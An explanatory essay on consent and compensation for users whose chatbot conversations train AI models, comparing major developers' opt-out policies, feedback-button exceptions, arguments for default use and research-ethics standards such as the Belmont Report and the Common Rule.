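# Consent and compensation for users whose conversations train AI models

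## How a conversation becomes training data

Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and GitHub Copilot run on large language models, programs that write by predicting which words are likely to follow. Developers build these models in two stages. They first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In the second stage, called post-training, they use examples of good answers, and people's judgements of better and worse ones, to shape how the model behaves towards its users. These examples and judgements are called alignment data. Developers can pay annotators to write, rank or label answers. They can also collect alignment data from deployment users, the people who use the released product for their own purposes.

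Most large American AI developers collect users' conversations as training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six such companies and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats unless the user objects. This is an opt-out rule, whereas under an opt-in rule a company may use a conversation only if the user has agreed first. Companies rarely pay users under either rule. People disagree about whether a right to refuse is enough, or whether companies should ask beforehand, pay, or settle terms with users as a group.

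### From the chat window to the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter disputing a hospital bill and uploads the bill. The first draft names the wrong insurer, so the user types a correction, gets a second draft, says thank you and presses the thumbs-up button.

The company logs all of this and usually more. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, revised in October 2026, Google records prompts, uploaded files, answers, the model's intermediate reasoning steps, feedback, device details and a rough location. Companies define "the conversation" differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, includes the whole exchange, the user's style settings and data from its Chrome tool, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* It excludes the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the chat. GitHub's *Updates to our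 Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* makes a similar distinction for code. GitHub does not train on code stored in a private repository, where access to a project's files is restricted, but it may train on snippets that pass through its assistant, Copilot, while someone is working there.

When the company selects chats for training, it has to leave out those of users who have refused this use and those held in a private mode, which OpenAI and Google call "temporary" and Anthropic calls "incognito".

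Next the company tries to remove information that identifies the user. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, and runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive details. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* gives only a general assurance that the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Meta mentions de-identifying "certain data" and discarding duplicates and low-quality material. Among the companies whose policies King and colleagues read, only Microsoft specified what it strips from chats, including names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses and account identifiers. Even a thorough filter can delete the patient's name from the hospital bill but leave the diagnosis, the date of the operation and the quarrel with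 the insurer, which might be enough for an acquaintance to identify the patient.

Human reviewers then read some conversations. At Google, these reviewers include staff of outside contractors. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them.

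The user in the example gave two kinds of feedback. The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a deliberate rating, and so is a choice between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. The correction and the thanks are implicit feedback, from which a developer can infer a judgement the user wasn't asked to give. A developer can likewise guess that someone who rephrases a question three times was not satisfied. To gather such signals in bulk, a developer can run another model over the logs to mark the turns in which a user corrects the chatbot, repeats a request or accepts an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic cover the thumbs buttons in their help articles on training but not this kind of inference, so it is unclear from those articles how much of it they do.

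The exchange can now enter training in two main ways. The developer can use it as an example, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make a good reply to the request (here the second draft, or a reviewer's improved version of it) more probable. Or the developer can use the user's judgement to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers to requests. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the estimated chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these estimates fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers to many requests, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make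 answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The two drafts of the hospital letter could form a pair, with the first marked as rejected and the second as approved. The comparison would be rough because the second draft benefited from the correction. When a response has only a thumbs-up and no alternative to compare it with, the developer can train on the plain label, good or bad.

Users cannot withdraw a conversation once a model has been trained on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat or switching training off keeps the chat out of future training, but it stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. King and colleagues write that isolating the effect of any one piece of training data is practically impossible, which makes it hard to tell what a given person's chats contributed.

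### The user's part and the annotator's

An annotator gets a task, written instructions and a wage, and knows that the output is training material. The prompt may well be one the annotator would never have thought to ask. A user of a deployed model has no instructions and is trying to solve a real problem, such as writing a letter to an insurer. Nobody checks the user's ratings against a guideline, and their accuracy varies. But the user often knows things the annotator can't, such as whether the letter named the right insurer or whether the code ran.

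A single conversation can involve both kinds of work. At Google, the user supplies the request and context, then a reviewer grades the response and writes a better one, but only the reviewer takes part as a worker. Anthropic puts "data that our users or crowd workers provide" under one heading in its list of training sources that may contain personal data, and there may be little difference between the two as training data.

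Companies can also train on the conversations of users who pay for a personal plan. Anthropic's training setting covers its paid Pro and Max plans as well as its free one, and GitHub's rule covers Copilot Pro and Pro+ as well as Copilot Free. Both companies distinguish between personal and business accounts rather than between free and paid personal plans.

### The rules in force in late 2026

Companies' wording can make it unclear which kind of rule they have. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* announced that consumers would get at least 15 days' notice and be able to opt out of training, and summed this up as "we will always ask first". By the definitions above, giving notice and treating silence as consent is not asking first. Anthropic writes that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to", which sounds like opt-in. But Wheeler (2025), writing for Open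 Terms Archive, a project that records changes in online services' terms, classed the same terms as opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, because they permit training unless the user disables the setting.

For personal accounts, the terms that six companies published between March and October 2026 compare as follows.

| Company | Default | Way to refuse | Retention | Business customers |
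|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Privacy portal or data controls; Temporary Chat; a separate control for full coding environments in Codex | No period on its training page | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats unless the setting is off; new users meet the choice at sign-up | Privacy settings; incognito chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Separate commercial terms |
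| Google | Trains on chats while "Keep activity" is on | Turn "Keep activity" off; temporary chats | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 or 36 months or no limit; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Work and school accounts may have other terms |
| Meta | Trains on interactions with its AI features | Objection form in the EU; no general switch elsewhere, by press accounts | No fixed period on its training page | No separate rule on its training page |
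| Microsoft | Trains on Copilot chats unless the user opts out | Two switches, for typed and for voice conversations | 18 months of history | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
| GitHub | Trains on Copilot interactions unless the user opts out | Privacy settings | No period in its announcement | No training on Business or Enterprise accounts |

Meta's policy is the hardest of these to establish. The company says it adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised people in the EU a notice with a link to an objection form. There is less information about users elsewhere. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out, though anyone could keep a chat out of future training by deleting it. In November 2025, the fact-checking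 outlet PolitiFact still answered "No" when it asked whether users could opt out. In May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, which runs in an environment that the company says even Meta cannot see into. If the design works as described, Meta cannot read these chats or train on them. But users have to choose this mode, and the existing policy still applies to ordinary chats.

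Opting out of training also restricts less than the setting's label suggests. Microsoft's opt-out stops the company from training its generative models on future conversations, but not from using them for "other general product or system improvements", advertising or security. In January 2025, Microsoft told users that opting out would also exclude past conversations (Microsoft, 2025), but on its current support page it promises to exclude only future ones. Google may process chats into anonymised data and use that data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses, and it keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years.

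### When a rating overrides a refusal

The feedback buttons create another exception to the opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around the rated answer. Anthropic has a similar rule. When a user presses either button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, without the user's ID, and may use it for research and training. Wheeler notes that this applies even to users who have opted out.

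When someone with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects their chats from the previous 24 hours, including any uploads and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material. Google keeps it for up to three years and uses it to develop its products and machine-learning technologies.

Training a reward model on a thumbs-down requires the request and the answer, and often the earlier turns that gave the request its meaning. It's less clear why it would require the turns after the rated answer, or a different chat from the same morning. The companies treat pressing the button as new permission, separate from the general setting, which is a reasonable interpretation when the user knows the rule. But someone who only wants to complain that an answer about a medication was wrong may release the whole discussion of the illness.

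Oddly, the exception also makes the opt-out depend on how a user objects to an answer. A user who has opted out can type "that's wrong, the dose is lower", which is implicit feedback, and the opt-out still applies. But pressing thumbs-down to make the same point allows the conversation to be used for training.

Users could easily miss the exception to the opt-out. OpenAI describes it in its help-centre article, but the 13 March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, on the company's main website, includes the opt-out without the exception.

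### What six developers' policies allowed in 2025

Scattered disclosure of this sort was one of the main findings of King and colleagues at Stanford, who made the most systematic comparison of these terms. The six companies they studied, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. For each company, the team started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to any document about the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to collect the policies users would see at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. In total, they collected 28 documents.

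The team coded the documents by hand, labeling each passage by the practice it described. The categories came from the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest American state privacy law, with some from European data protection law. The team also created categories for practices specific to language models, such as training on chats. A second member checked each coder's work. The summary tables list a "Yes", "No" or "Not Specified" for every company on each practice.

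The authors coded five of the six companies as training on users' chats by default. They coded Amazon as "Not Specified" because its written policies didn't cover this, but they still count it among the six because a notice in its chatbot's interface told users that Amazon might keep their interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". They coded Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, though elsewhere they write that all six appear to keep some chat data without limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Four of the companies accept users aged 13 to 18. Microsoft said it does not train on minors' data, and Google said it does so only if they opt in. Meta and OpenAI did not distinguish minors from adults, so the authors infer that they probably do train on minors' data. All six companies typically exempted business customers' data, which the authors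 call a two-tiered system. The authors had to piece together OpenAI's practices from six documents.

The finding that all six developers train on chats by default depends on the date. In May 2025 Anthropic used chats for training only if the user had explicitly opted in, so the count based on the documents as collected would have been five at most, with Amazon's inclusion resting on that one notice. Anthropic announced its move from opt-in to opt-out before the paper came out, and the authors updated their coding for that company alone. Their table therefore shows Anthropic as of the autumn and the other five developers as of the spring. A footnote wrongly describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, though the main text has it right. The text also groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, but the table lists Google as offering one. Google's present notice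 does describe a way to opt out.

A deeper limit is that policies record only what a company reserves the right to do. Several of the policies said that the company "may" or "could" train on chats, and the authors assumed that it does unless it says otherwise. Meta's later description of its training data supports this reading, at least for Meta. No policy can show how many conversations any of these companies uses, or which ones.

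### Two changes of default

Anthropic gave up its opt-in rule on 28 August 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that it would now train on their chats and coding sessions if they allowed it, and that this would improve Claude's skills and its detection of scams and abuse. The change excluded its business, government and education products and access through its API. The new terms applied only to new chats and old ones that a user resumed. Existing users had to choose a setting by a deadline or stop using Claude. The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* reported an initial deadline of 28 September, and Anthropic later moved the effective date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

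When Anthropic changed the default, it also changed how long it keeps conversations. It now keeps the chats of users who allow training for up to five years, and the chats of those who refuse for 30 days. Anthropic said longer storage helps it develop models and improve safety. For conversations that users had rated, the new period was shorter than an earlier one, since in 2024 Anthropic was keeping submitted feedback for ten years.

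GitHub followed on 24 April 2026, when it began to train on the prompts, suggestions, code snippets and surrounding context of people using Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise accounts were exempt. Users who had already told GitHub not to collect this data for product improvement stayed opted out automatically. GitHub may also share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, for AI development, and a user's opt-out applies there too. It will not pass the data to outside model providers for their own training. For users in Europe and the UK, GitHub relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh the company's interests.

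Anthropic users could ignore the notice for a time, but eventually had to make a selection before chatting again. GitHub, by contrast, began collecting training data on 24 April from Copilot users who had ignored its notice. Opting out later stops only future collection.

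## The case for using conversations by default with a right to refuse

When GitHub announced its new default, it wrote that the change follows "established industry practices" and will improve its models "for all users". The first reason is weak, because people dispute the practice itself. OpenAI and Anthropic also give the second reason, and others have built a broader defence around it.

Two research groups made this case while commenting on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to European data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would confirm in statute that developers may train AI on personal data without consent, subject to safeguards and a right to object. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), broadly supports this. CERRE members including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft backed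 the project, though CERRE attributes the views to the report's authors alone. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues for the change more forcefully in its comments to the Commission. Both groups write about personal data in general, and ICLE focuses mostly on text from the public web, so some of their reasoning needs adapting to chats.

Under this position, a developer may train on chats without asking, as long as it tells users, protects the data and stops when someone objects.

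### The service as the return for the data

CERRE describes personal data as a form of currency. People use search engines and AI assistants without paying, and firms use the data to sell adverts, improve products and train models. AI users may get more than access, because the data also improves the service. For example, a translation tool trained on more kinds of speech translates better for its users.

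This argument is strongest for free plans. Every answer costs the developer money. Anthropic promises not to sell users' data and to keep adverts out of Claude, so a free user who also refuses training gives the company very little in return.

This argument is harder to apply to subscribers. OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*, and Anthropic and GitHub also enrol paying users. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), from the anoni.net community, notes that Google's help pages don't distinguish between paid and free Gemini plans. Microsoft may be a partial exception, since Magic Mirror Security, a software vendor, lists Microsoft 365 Personal and Family among the subscriptions that Microsoft excludes from training.

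A defender can reply that a subscription buys heavier use or a stronger model, and that the data keeps the price down. That may be true, but a subscriber who refuses pays the same price as one who doesn't, and GitHub assures people who opt out that they keep every AI feature. If customers can withhold their data and lose nothing, the data is closer to a donation than a payment, and this applies to free users too. A defender can still appeal to reciprocity and argue that people who get something for nothing ought to give something back. That argument is reasonable for free users, but much less so for people paying every month.

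Google and OpenAI do give users something in return for their data in other products. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) covers developers who connect their own software to Gemini. Google uses prompts and answers from the free quota to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them, but it does not use those from the paid quota for this purpose. A later version extends the paid terms to free use of AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out models, if the user's account has access to a project with active billing. The split between paid and free use remained in May 2026, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms. Under the 2024 terms, the paid data protections also applied to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK who used the free quota, so Google could offer at least some free service there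 without taking the data in return.

OpenAI gives some organisations free tokens, the fragments of words by which it bills them, in exchange for sharing their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, sharing is off until the organisation's owner turns it on. Eligible organisations then get up to a million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and ten million on a group of smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lower usage tiers. The allowance covers only traffic that the organisation shares. OpenAI's help pages for individual users don't mention a comparable offer.

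The currency argument works only if users can judge what they are giving up, and CERRE itself finds that they systematically can't. They do not see how a firm combines their data with other records, how long it keeps the data or what it infers. CERRE concludes that regulators rely too heavily on consent, but it is also difficult to call the exchange fair when users don't know what they are giving up.

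### Better models for everyone

Providers mainly argue that users share the benefits of training on their conversations. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone" and says that users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer, and better at solving the user's own problems. Anthropic adds that training on chats makes its abuse detection less likely to flag harmless conversations.

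Economists would recognise training on users' conversations as a public-good problem. Suppose a product has N users. Each user's conversations improve the model by an amount worth b to every user, and contributing them means losing privacy that the user values at c. If everyone contributes, each user gains Nb − c. But a user deciding alone compares c only with b, the benefit they get from their own conversations. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 million users, c is one dollar and b is one ten-millionth of a dollar. Each user gains nine dollars if all contribute, yet can save almost a dollar by refusing. If the company asks first, purely self-interested users refuse, and everyone ends up worse off. If it uses conversations by default, people without strong feelings stay in and the model improves. Real benefits would shrink as conversations accumulate, but the reasoning explains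 why someone might favour the default without wanting to trick users.

A right to refuse lets free-riding continue, because people who opt out still get the improved model. Defenders accept this because they think it does little harm and accommodates the people who object most. A model does not wear out with use, so people who opt out take nothing from those who contribute, and losing a few people's chats hardly affects the result. ICLE quotes the Cologne Higher Regional Court, which found that in AI training an individual's data "hardly ever has a measurable influence".

 

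Business customers, however, whom the companies chose to exempt by default, are a much larger group of free-riders than users who refuse. Conversely, a free user whose chats helped train a model may not get access to it if the developer reserves it for subscribers.

The defence also depends on most people staying in. The shared benefit justifies the practice if they know about the setting and are happy to help, but if they stay in because they have never heard of it, the company benefits from their data without their goodwill.

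### A small burden and an easy refusal

Defenders say training does little harm to any one person, because the developer strips identifying details, mixes the conversation with millions of others and looks for general patterns. Microsoft also doesn't train its Copilot models on uploaded files, whatever the user's settings.

Anyone who still objects can turn the setting off. ICLE points out that European law already lets firms carry out direct marketing until a person objects. The Omnibus would give people an unconditional right to object to AI training, without having to give reasons relating to their own situation.

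The Cologne court's remark supports this argument less than it supports the one about free-riding. The court was considering whether a developer needs each individual record, and the case concerned publicly available data. Even a conversation that is worthless for training can embarrass the person who wrote it if a reviewer recognises them or someone steals the logs.

Judging by the companies' own advice, the burden also seems to depend on what people type. Microsoft tells Copilot users not to provide confidential or sensitive data that they would not want it to use, including anything that might reveal their religion, sexual orientation or health, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. Someone asking for a recipe can easily comply, but someone who wants help writing a useful letter to dispute a hospital bill has to include health information.

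Refusing takes a few clicks once a user has found the switch, but OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. As evidence of consent fatigue, CERRE cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that reading every privacy policy a typical internet user comes across would take about 76 working days a year. CERRE uses the figure to argue against consent requests, but a user needs much the same knowledge to decide whether to opt out.

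### Why companies ask businesses first

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all exclude business accounts from training by default. This is odd if opting out is such a light burden, since businesses could most easily employ someone to manage the setting. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises organisations that their data stays confidential and "entirely owned by you". CERRE acknowledges in a footnote that business cloud services protect data rather than treating it as currency, but it does not explain why consumers should be treated differently.

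Confidentiality is the best explanation. A hospital or law firm holds other people's confidential information, and an employee has no authority to release it. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans with institutional code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval. OpenAI requires organisations that opt in to confirm that they have permission to share the data. Anthropic handles commercial customers' data on their behalf, so the customer decides how it is used.

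These are good reasons to ask an organisation before training on its data, but personal accounts also contain other people's secrets. A freelance programmer with a Copilot Pro plan may owe clients the same confidentiality as a large firm does, and a user asking for advice about a divorce is writing about a spouse who never agreed to the use of that information. The companies decide whether to ask first based on the type of account, which only roughly matches who has a duty of confidentiality.

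Bargaining power probably explains the rest. Large customers have lawyers who read the terms, and they can take a big contract to a competitor. This explains the exclusion but doesn't justify it. It is awkward for defenders of default use that the customers best equipped to judge the trade are the ones who get asked. Defenders can answer that businesses have more to lose, because a leaked product plan might cost a firm millions, while most personal chats would interest nobody. That is plausible for most chats, though not for those about illness, debt or crime. So the exclusion doesn't refute the case for default use, but it means defenders need evidence about how much consumers have to lose.

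### What asking first might cost

ICLE argues that consent "does not scale", even for data that a company collects from its own users, because training sets can contain billions of documents and people may later withdraw consent. This is persuasive for text from the public web, since a developer cannot find everyone mentioned in it. But a chatbot company can ask each registered user through their account, and one answer can cover all of that person's chats. Anthropic, for example, made its existing users choose a setting in 2025. Withdrawal is no easier to handle under an opt-out rule, and ICLE's solution for opt-outs, leaving the data out of future training runs, could also work for withdrawn consent.

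CERRE is more concerned that some groups would be missing from the data if users had to opt in. Models serve people badly when the training data underrepresents them, and the EU has 24 official languages, most of them with far less digital text than English. If mainly enthusiasts agreed to share their chats, a model might learn too much from them. However, CERRE's examples come from face recognition, web text and language technology, not from a comparison of consent rules for chats. The current default also leaves out most conversations on business accounts.

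CERRE also reports that most people click "accept all" on cookie banners within seconds. If they treated a question about training the same way, developers would lose little data by asking first. A defender of the default could reply that cookie banners make accepting the easiest choice, and that a neutral question would draw many more refusals. That is quite possible, but then the default collects conversations from many people who would refuse if asked fairly. The defender would have to rely on the public-good argument that these refusals would leave everyone worse off.

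Anthropic's history gives some reason to doubt that a company must use conversations by default to build a competitive model. It developed several generations of Claude before it dropped its opt-in rule, even if more conversations would have made the models better.

### Catching abuse and building new models

Companies also look at conversations to fix faults and catch misuse. OpenAI separates these purposes from training in its rules for developers. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, which connects other software to its models. It usually keeps these logs for up to 30 days, even for customers who have not let it train on their data. Similarly, its consumer opt-out stops staff from reading chats to improve models, but not from reading them to give support or deal with legal matters.

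The arguments for default use are much stronger for abuse detection. Scammers would opt out of monitoring, so a right to refuse would defeat its purpose. Monitoring also benefits other users directly, and the company can delete the logs after a short period. None of this applies to training a new general model. A developer can train one without any particular person's chats and gains a product to sell.

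Some uses fall in between, such as Anthropic's training of its safeguards models on flagged conversations. The argument from abuse covers this use fairly well, because improving a detector is close to operating one. But according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may also use flagged conversations to advance its "safety research", a broader purpose that the argument would cover only in part.

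Repairs are also hard to separate from training. An engineer can fix a broken file upload by looking at the failed request. But if the chatbot keeps naming the wrong insurer, the developer may have to retrain it on examples of the mistake, which produces a new model. The objections to training still apply, even if the developer calls this a repair.

### The facts in dispute

Several of these arguments depend on facts that the providers' statements don't establish. Not opting out is poor evidence of acceptance unless most users know about the setting and can find it. Shared benefit justifies the default only if users' conversations improve models more than data from volunteers, annotators or other models could. The burden on users is small only if filtering works well and leaks are rare, including for people who discuss their health or their clients. The case against asking first depends on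 how the people who would agree differ from those who remain after others opt out, and it matters only if that difference produces a worse model.

The exchange argument depends on the claim that, without the data, companies would have to shrink free plans or charge more for subscriptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub give no figures for this when they explain why they train on users' conversations.

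## The case for asking first

Researchers who study people usually have to ask them for permission first, and over several decades they have worked out in some detail what a fair request involves. People who favour an opt-in rule for chats can use the same standard. A company would explain what it wants to do with a user's conversations, check that the user understands, and train on them only if the user agrees.

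### The standard for research on people

The American standard comes from the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) republishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment was widely available.

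The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or would find it hard to refuse. AI companies that train on consumers' chats by default but exempt businesses, which can bargain, can be criticized on similar grounds.

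Informed consent puts respect for persons into practice, and the Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Investigators have to tell people about the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, and their right to ask questions and withdraw at any time. They also have to make sure people understand, sometimes by testing them, and this duty grows with the risk. Consent obtained through threats or excessive rewards doesn't count.

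The commission thought research subjects should get more information than patients do, because subjects take on risks that their own care doesn't require. It therefore suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who knows they don't need to take part and is deciding whether to help anyway. This reasoning applies well to chatbots. A user who wants help with a letter to an insurer about a hospital bill has to let the company process the bill, but doesn't have to let it train on the bill. By this standard, a sentence about training in the general terms of service would not be enough.

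Making consent voluntary is easier. When Anthropic changed its default in 2025, for example, it required existing users to choose whether their conversations could be used for training, but they were free to refuse.

In research, an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, usually examines a study before it starts, so not everything is left to the subject. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), such a board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review.

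### Why product training usually falls outside the rules

The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, turns these principles into legal duties, but only for some research. The Social Security Administration's version of the text, *To what does this policy apply?*, applies the rule to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company training its own chatbot with its own money usually falls outside it. When the government revised the rule in 2017, it considered covering studies without federal funding but dropped the idea, according to Relias Media's *HHS Issues Final Rule for Research, Common Rule Changes*.

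Even with federal money, the work would have to count as research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A team would meet this definition if it wanted to find out whether a model learns more from users' corrections than from their ratings, and to publish the answer. But if the team only wanted its coding assistant to write better code, it could say it was building a product rather than doing research.

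The work would also have to involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom an investigator gathers information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains. Private information includes anything a person has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public. The hospital bill with the patient's name on it fits this almost exactly. If the company removes the name and account details, the patient may no longer be a human subject, because the definition covers only people whose identity the investigator knows or could readily find out.

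Researchers can also reuse existing records without consent if they record the information in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, and don't contact the people concerned or try to re-identify them. Hooper Lundy's *Federal Agencies Issue Revised Common Rule*, a law firm's summary, explains that this exemption generally covers the reuse of information collected for some other purpose, not the original collection. Chats that a company logged to answer its users could fit this description. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, privacy advocates doubt that the rule's idea of "identifiable" protects people well enough, because new techniques make it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

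A federally funded university team that received chat logs stripped of identifying details from a company might be free to train a model on them without asking anyone. This complicates the argument from research ethics for an opt-in rule. Companies fall outside the Common Rule partly because they are privately funded, but even if it covered them, its exemptions would allow much of what they now do. The Belmont Report's reasoning about volunteers supports asking first better than the Common Rule does.

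If the team kept the users' names, it would need consent unless an ethics board waived the requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a board may do so only if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research "could not practicably be carried out" otherwise. A chatbot company would struggle to meet the last condition, since it can ask every account holder for consent.

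Computing researchers adapted the Belmont principles to their own field in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). The report mainly covers computer security research, but addresses corporate researchers as well as academics. It adds a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results. It also extends protection to people who are not subjects of a study but whom it might harm.

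Several of their recommendations apply directly to chats. They wrote that consent for one research purpose should not count as consent for another. They also wrote that researchers should not suggest that people will get better service if they agree or worse service if they refuse. GitHub's assurance that people who opt out keep every Copilot feature would satisfy the part about refusal.

Dittrich and colleagues accepted that researchers sometimes can't ask for consent, as when they study traffic from millions of people on a major internet link. They also suggested that network and platform owners might consent on their customers' behalf when researchers can't reach the customers. That makes some sense when an outside researcher approaches a platform, but much less when the platform is the researcher, since the company would be giving itself permission.

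*The Menlo Report* has no legal force, so an AI company can ignore its recommendations. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report. When the department invited comments, the privacy group EPIC (2012) urged the department to follow federal privacy laws rather than adopt unenforceable principles that gave individuals few rights.

### A research study beside a consumer chatbot

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between chats collected for research and chats collected from ordinary users. The researchers recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants, and had each chat with one of 20 language models. Participants chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. As they chatted, they wrote private notes on why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. The researchers collected 2,155 conversations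 and 10,174 notes, and showed that the notes could help train assistants to give answers better suited to the user.

The table sets the study's terms beside those for personal Claude accounts.

| Element | ThoughtTrace | Claude, personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | An ethics board approved the study beforehand | The Common Rule requires none for privately funded product work |
| Agreement | Participants clicked "I Agree" before starting | New users meet the choice at sign-up; training is allowed unless the setting is off |
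| Stated purpose | To investigate how people interact with chatbots | To train and improve models |
| Check on understanding | A short quiz after a tutorial | A choice of setting, which doesn't test understanding |
| Pay | An hourly rate above the minimum wage | None; Pro and Max users pay Anthropic |
| Stopping | Participants could leave at any time without penalty | Users can turn training off and keep using Claude |
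| Identity | A promise of anonymity; age range, occupation and country stay in the dataset | Anthropic cuts the link to the user's ID and filters sensitive details |
| What happens to the chats | Public release under an open licence | Storage for up to five years if the user allows training |

ThoughtTrace did better on review, prior agreement and pay, but not on information. The consent text, which Jin and colleagues print in full, says only that participants must be adults, may decline to answer questions and may stop at any time, and that the researchers will not receive their personal information. It doesn't mention that the team might publish the conversations or that others might train models on them. A reasonable volunteer would probably want to know both. Anthropic's users can at least learn about training from the setting. The quiz doesn't fill this gap, because the tutorial before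 it covered the task and the chat interface, not the later use of the data.

The right to withdraw was also limited. Participants could leave the study, but nobody can recall a public dataset once others have downloaded it. Chatbot users have a similar problem once a company has trained a model on their chats.

On the other hand, ThoughtTrace's participants had much more control over what they revealed. They knew they were in a study and could pick any task they liked, such as planning a trip, the tutorial's example, whereas someone disputing a hospital bill has to discuss the bill. The drawback for the researchers, which they acknowledge, is that people may behave differently when they know they will have to explain their thoughts.

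### Two experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through written posts. According to *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), Facebook showed one group fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

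The effects were tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

The public argument was mostly about consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock were based, decided that the study fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it "for internal purposes". Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded to the criticism in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma defended the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that its methods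 might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook changed what people saw in order to affect their mood, while a developer that trains on chats mostly uses what people would have typed anyway. But both rely on the idea that someone who accepts a service's general terms has agreed to everything in them.

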